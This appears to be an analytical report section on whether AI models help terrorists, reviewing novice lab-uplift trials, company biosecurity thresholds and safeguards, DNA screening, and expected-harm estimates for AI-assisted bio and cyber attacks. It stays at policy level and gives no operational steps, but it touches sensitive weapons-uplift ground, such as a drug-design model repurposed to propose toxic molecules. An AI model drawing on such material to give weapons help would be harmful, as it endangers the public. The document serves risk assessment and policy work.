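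In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to build a laboratory, buy materials without arousing suspicion or join the tasks into one continuous project, and nobody was looking for them. In other ways it was harder. Participants had 39 sessions, a total of 156 hours or about a month of full-time work, whereas a patient attacker could spend years, as Aum did. The rules also forbade study at home and advice from anyone else.

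The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped to pay for the study. It has an interest in reassuring results, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

### Written tests with the opposite result

Novices gained much more from AI in a study without any bench work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the study's main measure, novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than those with only the internet. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, but novices with AI still gave wrong answers more than four times out of five.

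Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become experts. Only ten people took the written tests, and some of the study's participants already had experience of testing AI models or writing prompts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

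The one exception was a long virology task in which AI users did no better than the other participants. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task. AI's advantage elsewhere therefore seems to have come mostly from help with finding and sorting information, which matters much less once someone has the right document. This explanation is tentative because errors in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

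About nine in ten AI users gave no sign that safeguards had been much of an obstacle. The models date from 2025, and companies have changed their biology safeguards since then.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because a person can choose the right answer about why an experiment failed and still contaminate the next one. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly points out that existing tests rely on the clear charts and images that scientists select for publication, while ordinary laboratory work produces ambiguous images, conflicting observations and failed experiments.

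### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Hong's result could mean either that the novices lacked the practical skill to use good advice or that the advice was bad. If the advice was bad, better models could remove the obstacle without anyone becoming more skilled.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA assembly task, in which people had to choose the right pieces and method before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have asked for the correct pieces. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical work with a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

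The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), not 21% (12 out of 56). The 41% is probably somewhat too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Practical skill was still an obstacle, since most people with a workable plan failed, but many others had failed before reaching that stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

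No published trial of comparable size appears to have tested 2026 models in the laboratory. The nearest evidence comes from tests of the models alone. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint often corrected them. An expert could supply that hint, but a novice probably wouldn't know the model needed one.

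Forecasters who learned Hong's result made more cautious predictions about future trials. In Parry and colleagues' second survey, the median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the notebooks were reanalysed, and the reanalysis gives some reason to expect higher percentages.

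### Trained people

A trained biologist needs less help from AI than a novice, but is better able to spot its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Endo, a virologist trying to grow bacteria, was in roughly that position. The review also cites a finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA, but many of Hong's participants would have needed accurate written guidance before they started.

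In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. "Could support" is broad, since research on how a disease spreads may help a vaccine maker as well as a weapons programme. The cases show that people with relevant training use chatbots for sensitive work, but they don't show that any of these people wanted a weapon.

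METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, stresses that Hong's trial addressed only one threat, a novice who wants to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work could be dangerous. Researchers therefore know the most about novices, who are the least likely to succeed.

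### How Anthropic applies its thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in practice replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed both models between the two thresholds "with some uncertainty".

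Anthropic reached the same judgement about a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce experts.

Hong's trial does not necessarily contradict the CB-1 judgement, even though AI did not help novices to finish the core tasks. The models in the trial were more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and a company can apply a threshold as a precaution. Unnecessary safeguards lose the company some customers and annoy biologists, but people could die if necessary ones are missing.

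Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which specialists spent up to 16 hours on a scientific problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take people 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

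One of the two problems concerned viruses that infect bacteria, which can give some evidence of biological skill without creating a threat to people. The 15 days are the graders' estimate, not a measured difference between people with and without the model. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, but they had no way to check this.

Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below the CB-2 threshold. He is less confident about the method, because each model does a little better than the last, Anthropic decides that the improvement isn't enough to matter, and outsiders don't know what score would be enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' characteristic errors, and he doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal it in advance.

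His doubt is reasonable. If poor judgement is the main thing keeping the models below the threshold, a modest improvement in judgement, or an expert who supplies it, could suddenly make their other abilities useful. LabBench's one-sentence hints point to the same possibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for new weapons since the previous report. The new threshold may be better, but the change makes judgements from different months harder to compare. If the company published which results would count as crossing the threshold, outsiders could check its decisions.

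The thresholds affect who can use a model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards as it learns what they block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many innocent requests, but kept them for sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. Having to apply for access should deter most terrorists, though a trained insider such as the suspected sender of the 2001 letters might well qualify.

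### Biological design tools

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool is a specialised AI system, trained on data about proteins, genes or chemicals, that proposes molecules or makes predictions about them. Drug companies use such tools to look for medicines.

The best-known warning about AI in this field comes from an experiment in which researchers set a drug-design system to look for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated 40,000 toxic candidates in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), which also notes that many scientists consider present precautions sufficient. The candidates were only descriptions in a computer. Somebody would still have had to pick one, find a way to make it, obtain the ingredients and test whether it behaved as predicted.

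Design tools therefore require more expertise than chatbots do. The user has to frame the problem, run specialised software, tell a promising result from a useless one, and then make and test the substance. Most terrorists can't do this, and those who could would have little need for a new substance when known ones are deadly enough. The tools matter more for states and for well-funded groups with scientists. They could also make a rare successful attack worse if they helped someone create a threat that doctors couldn't treat.

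The two kinds of system are becoming harder to tell apart. An AI agent can operate specialised software for a user who doesn't understand it, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that such combinations can do more than the underlying model alone, or give help that the model would otherwise withhold. The review also lists automated laboratories as a concern. They could reduce the need for practical laboratory skills, but a laboratory's owner would see the order and could refuse it.

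### DNA orders and other barriers outside the model

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with lists of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks are among the most useful barriers, and they could stop an attacker from getting the DNA even if a model has helped. This matters most when the attacker uses an open-weight model.

DNA screening works only if suppliers do it. Gounder, a physician, argues that Anthropic's five cases expose gaps in this screening and in American rules for risky research, and that the company blocked the users even though no law required it to. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders would protect people whichever AI model an attacker used, but it would do nothing about chemical weapons or a scientist who already has access to a dangerous organism.

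Governments restrict certain chemicals and pathogens, and police can notice odd purchases, accidents or smells. Aum's neighbours complained of a smell in 1993, nearly two years before the subway attack, but nobody investigated far enough to find out what the cult was doing. If an attack succeeds, hospitals and public health agencies can still limit the harm through early detection and treatment.

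### Nuclear and radiological weapons

For nuclear weapons, materials matter much more than advice. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states produce in large, expensive plants and keep under guard, and no AI model can supply either. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult examined in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016), bought a sheep station in Australia in the hope of mining uranium, but never came close to building a bomb. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is simpler because hospitals and industry use suitable sources. But an attacker would have to steal or buy one, could be injured handling it, and might set off radiation detectors. Such a weapon would probably cause more fear and expense than deaths. For both kinds of weapon, guarding the material does more good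 than restricting what a chatbot can explain.

### Whether AI could join intent to skill

People who worry most about AI and biological weapons often argue that few people with the skill to kill enormous numbers of people have wanted to. AI could give that skill to those who do want to, most of whom lack it.

The strength of this argument depends on how much more common AI makes the necessary skill, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a country of 300 million people, one in a million wants to cause an epidemic and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. That makes 300 people with the intent and, if the two traits are unrelated, an average of 0.03 with both. If AI made the skill 1.4 times as common, in line with the best estimate from Hong's combined results, the average would rise to about 0.04, and the argument would be fairly weak. If AI gave the skill to one person in a hundred,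 the average would rise to three, and the argument would be frightening.

The evidence from 2025 favours the first case for novices. Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, even with a free laboratory and no risk of arrest. Jia and colleagues are still right that some skills are easier than people assume. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, although many specialists had expected them to fail. The novices struggled to complete the whole sequence of tasks, partly because the models gave bad advice.

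A lack of laboratory skill probably still limited lone novices in 2025, but this is less certain now. It is less of a barrier for a small group with one trained member, which can judge the model's answers, repeat failed experiments and keep going for years. Groups that intend to cause harm can also gain skill by recruiting scientists, as Aum and al-Qaeda both did. Chemical weapons are a more immediate danger from such a group than biological ones, since Aum made a chemical weapon without AI.

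METR wants researchers to run trials like Hong's about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which AI companies released four new frontier models. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than the money. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and some trained biologists among the participants would answer many of the questions that the written tests and company exercises leave unanswered.

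## Estimates of the overall risk

Repeating Hong's trial with newer models would reveal more about one step in one kind of attack. It would not show how many people would attempt such an attack, or how many would die if it worked. To estimate the danger as a whole, risk analysts combine these parts in a formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is the number of attempts per year, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the average harm from each success. Expected harm is a long-run average, so it may be very different from the actual harm in a particular year.

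### A worked example

Suppose a country faces ten ordinary attacks a year, such as stabbings and shootings, and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone attempts a catastrophic one. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that AI makes ordinary attacks somewhat more common and more successful, and doubles the chance that a catastrophic attempt succeeds.

| Type of attack | Expected deaths a year without AI | Expected deaths a year with AI |
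|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 × 0.2 × 5 = 10 | 12 × 0.25 × 5 = 15 |
| Catastrophic | 0.001 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 5 | 0.001 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 10 |

AI adds five deaths a year in both cases. An analyst who studies stabbings and one who studies engineered diseases could therefore disagree about where the danger lies, and each be right about the part they study.

Neither could easily prove it from experience. The catastrophe would go from once in 20,000 years to once in 10,000, so the historical record would almost certainly contain no example either way. Successful ordinary attacks would rise from two a year to three. The country might record 20 in the decade before AI and 30 in the decade after, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five even if AI had made no difference.

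The terms can also move in opposite directions. If AI encouraged five incompetent people to join the original ten attackers, and each newcomer had a 5% chance of success, the average success rate would fall from 20% to 15%, but expected deaths would rise from 10 to 11.25.

### Judging the direction of each term

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang applied this formula to catastrophic terrorism. They mainly examined whether more civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers would increase the danger as AI improves. They considered three ways this could happen: fighters could bring skills and weapons out of war zones, AI could help people plan attacks, and AI could help separate groups find partners and work together.

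They rated how likely each of these is to raise each term, using the British intelligence agencies' probability scale. On that scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability transfer from war zones | Unlikely now and later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Moderate |
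| AI-assisted planning | A realistic possibility now, likely later | A realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Low |

Battlefield training mainly affects the success rate. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang cite research finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home and joined a plot, but that those plots were more likely to kill.

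On planning, they point out that bomb-making manuals circulated freely for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because attackers still had to carry out the attacks. They expect more capable AI agents to make it easier to turn plans into action, but think delivering an attack in the real world is the step agents are furthest from being able to do.

The most speculative pathway is AI helping armed groups coordinate. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups through training, weapons and money, and AI might shorten that process for others. But nobody has yet observed AI enabling groups to cooperate in ways they couldn't before, and software can't easily supply the trust that such cooperation needs.

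Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang warn that these ratings express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. They would give a rating of "highly likely" if they were almost sure that the success rate would rise, whether from 5% to 5.1% or from 5% to 50%. Expected harm would go up by 2% in the first case and tenfold in the second, so multiplying the ratings together would not give an estimate of the risk.

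The ratings also assume that capable AI reaches armed groups at all. More than one pathway depends on this assumption, so adding the pathways together could count the same cause twice. But the pathways could also reinforce one another, for example if an experienced fighter used AI to plan. Overall, more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, by an unknown amount.

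### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues also tried to estimate the size of the change. They think AI companies' capability thresholds have an important gap, because a company that measures only what its model can do cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the harm. Their December 2025 cyber model covers nine kinds of attack, which they chose and refined with four cybersecurity specialists to represent a much larger range of attacks.

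Each scenario specifies a type of attacker, target and harm. Attackers are graded from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the highest-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions). In one scenario mid-level attackers use ransomware, and in another OC4 attackers disrupt infrastructure. Most terrorist groups would probably be near the bottom of the scale.

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the first two gives the attempt rate, so this is the same formula with that rate split into two factors. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

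The researchers first estimated the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. To estimate how AI would change each number in one scenario, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The experts judged how much an attacker would gain from an AI system that could solve problems of a given difficulty on two standard hacking tests. In principle, analysts can update the estimate when a new model scores higher, without starting again.

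Experts' time is scarce, so the team also had language models act as experts and estimate values for all the scenarios. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer drew a value for each factor from the range an estimator had given, combined the values into a total, and repeated this many times. This produced a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

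The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. In some scenarios it mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

The simulated experts are the weakest part of the method. They agreed fairly closely with the human experts about probabilities, but gave much lower estimates of how far AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They were also more certain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. If the humans were right, the model understates the risk. But the humans disagreed widely among themselves on the same questions, and nobody has checked either set of estimates against a record of real attacks.

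Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published them so that specialists could identify which number they disagreed with, which is difficult when one person calls a risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate". That is a good reason to publish uncertain figures, as long as newspapers and officials repeat the warning with them.

### Pricing catastrophes that have never happened

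Hacking is common enough to leave plenty of records. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder problem of catastrophes that have no precedent, including some that nobody has thought of and to which analysts therefore can't assign a probability. People also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, a mistake the paper calls the "Lucretius problem". In 2000, an estimate of the worst possible terrorist attack based only on earlier ones would have missed September 11.

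Under one proposal, a team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and anything that might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, would then estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Officials or company leaders would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise regularly. Each round would identify some events that have not happened and that nobody had imagined before.

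American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government gives insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Insurers can answer much of this from their records of what they have insured and where, but they can't use those records to work out how likely the attack is.

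The underlying mathematics comes from insurance. If *N* events happen in a period and the losses are *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, the total loss is:

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*

If events occur at an average rate of λ a year, independently of how much loss each one causes, the expected annual loss is λ times the average loss per event. Here λ is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate, so the result matches the formula at the start of this section. The longer version also gives the chance of an exceptionally bad year, which can't be read from an average. Carpenter and colleagues use a more general version of this model to argue that their process would give better estimates than relying on observed events alone.

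The method proposed in *Dark Speculation* could reduce both exaggeration and complacency, because it requires turning a vague fear into a chain of events that a sceptical underwriter can examine. The UN's expert survey did not require such detail, since it gave no date or minimum level of harm. But detail can also mislead, because a vivid story often feels more likely than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable. This is a good reason to keep the storytellers independent of the underwriters, as the paper recommends. Even then, the underwriters would be making an informed guess about an event with no track record. The paper sets out a method for estimating such risks, so it can't establish how large the risk from AI-assisted terrorism is.

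### Official threat assessments

Governments rarely publish figures for expected harm. Instead, they rank threats in words, using secret information that outsiders cannot check. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, mainly covers the following year. According to the radio station WFMD's summary of the assessment, lone attackers inspired by extremist ideologies are the most likely terrorist threat to the United States. They often use simple methods and need little coordination, while the Islamic State and al-Qaeda have lost much of their ability to carry out complex attacks.

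Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). She counted at least three Islamist attacks in the United States in 2025 and at least 15 plotters who were stopped, about half of whom had been in contact online with Islamist terrorists. Her remarks on AI covered hacking, weapons design and its use in recent wars, but not its use by terrorist groups.

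Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says that the assessment treats AI as a factor in many threats rather than as a separate threat. It also says that the report and the hearing barely mentioned AI-generated disinformation, which had been prominent two years earlier. At the 2024 hearing, the director of the CIA said that people in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Supporters of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda have made much more AI propaganda since then, so the little attention it received in 2026 may reflect the government's changed priorities more than a change in the threat.

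The US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence was more worried about AI. In August 2026, Republican and Democratic members published its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which looks back over 25 years of intelligence reforms. According to *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the committee urged intelligence agencies to prepare for rare and extreme "black swan" risks from AI. It warned that frontier models could make it easier for terrorists to plan and carry out more destructive attacks, and that AI companies would find it very hard to prevent this completely.

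Each of the two American documents fits one row of the worked example. An agency looking one year ahead will concentrate on lone attackers with simple weapons, because they are by far the most likely to strike within the year. A committee asking how the country might be surprised again will pay more attention to catastrophes. Neither document gives the numbers needed to tell which part of the risk is larger.

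European officials also emphasise continuity. Europol's survey for 2025 records the 45 attacks mentioned earlier and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences. Jihadists accounted for 24 of the attacks and 347 of the arrests. The survey describes extremists using AI mainly for propaganda and recruitment. Much of the AI-generated material was hateful but legal.

*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), an ICCT review of 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". This is useful evidence that security services had not seen AI transform terrorism, but most of the reports came out in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. The review also isn't fully independent of Europol's survey, because many of the same governments supplied the information for both.

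These assessments leave out most of the world's terrorism. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites the Global Terrorism Index's figure that about 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. A small improvement in the abilities of a group like Boko Haram could therefore lead to more deaths than a large improvement in those of lone attackers in Europe, without changing any of the European figures.

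### Which numbers are data

All of these estimates mix records with opinion, as the table shows.

| Source | Mostly data | Mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* | Past conflicts, attacks and known plots | Every rating of how AI will change a term |
| Murray and colleagues | Past cyberattacks, threat intelligence, models' test scores | What a test score means for a real attacker, and gaps in the records |
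| Carpenter and colleagues | Insurers' records of property and past losses | The stories and their probabilities |
| Official assessments | Attacks, arrests and disrupted plots | The ranking of threats and any forecast |

Even the data on how many plots go ahead depend on definitions. If each of Gabbard's 15 disrupted plotters had a separate plot, attackers went ahead in three cases out of 18, or 17%. ISD's review of the same country and year counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots, so attackers went ahead in 53% of cases. The figures differ partly because Gabbard counted only Islamists, while ISD used a much broader definition. An analyst could put either figure into the formula and call it an official or published success rate.

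Both figures also leave out people who gave up before anyone noticed them, and count an attack as having gone ahead even if it hurt nobody. Europol's figures follow each country's own classification of terrorist offences, so a stabbing that counts as terrorism in one country might count as ordinary murder in another.

### Why the estimates stay wide

Uncertainty grows when analysts multiply uncertain numbers. If each of the three terms for the catastrophic attack in the worked example could be three times too high or too low, the starting estimate of five deaths a year could be anything from about 0.2 to 135. If the errors are unrelated, they may partly cancel out, and the likely range is closer to seven times too high or too low. But they may well be related, since an analyst who overestimates what AI can do will probably overestimate its effect on all three terms.

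Past forecasts of rare catastrophes offer little help in choosing a figure within that range. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), the terrorism specialist Peter Bergen recalls that the US government was preoccupied with such weapons after September 11, but that terrorists only ever experimented with crude versions that killed few people. He still thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. He takes the new warnings more seriously because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians.

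AI executives know better than almost anyone what their models can do, so their warnings are good evidence about capability. But they have no special knowledge of how many terrorists want a biological weapon or could run a laboratory, and they have commercial and political reasons to emphasise how powerful their products are.

AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang cite two RAND studies. In the first, from January 2024, language models made no statistically significant difference to plans for a biological attack. The second, from December 2025, concluded that newer models could guide users through the technical work. The models had improved in between, but the studies also used different methods and measured different things, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the models improved. The cyber model is also out of date, because its "current"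 AI systems are from 2025. If the doubling rate that Lyptus Research found has continued, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete more than quadrupled over the following year.

Defences change too, so an estimate that improves the attackers' tools but leaves everything else as it was will be too high.

The lack of a counterfactual may become a bigger problem over time. Murray and colleagues could still estimate the risk from attackers who made little use of AI, because records from before AI use became common were fairly recent. As AI use spreads, fewer attackers will be without it, and the old records will be less comparable because weapons, policing and politics will have changed. Laboratory trials can still provide a comparison, but only for individual steps of an attack.

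Governments can still compare some precautions without knowing the total risk. A rule that halved the success rate of one kind of attack and changed nothing else would halve the expected harm from that kind of attack, whether the starting figure was five deaths a year or 135. But governments need the starting figure to decide how much the rule is worth. It would save an average of 2.5 lives a year in the first case and more than 67 in the second, so a burden on honest researchers that seems excessive in the first case might be easy to justify in the second.
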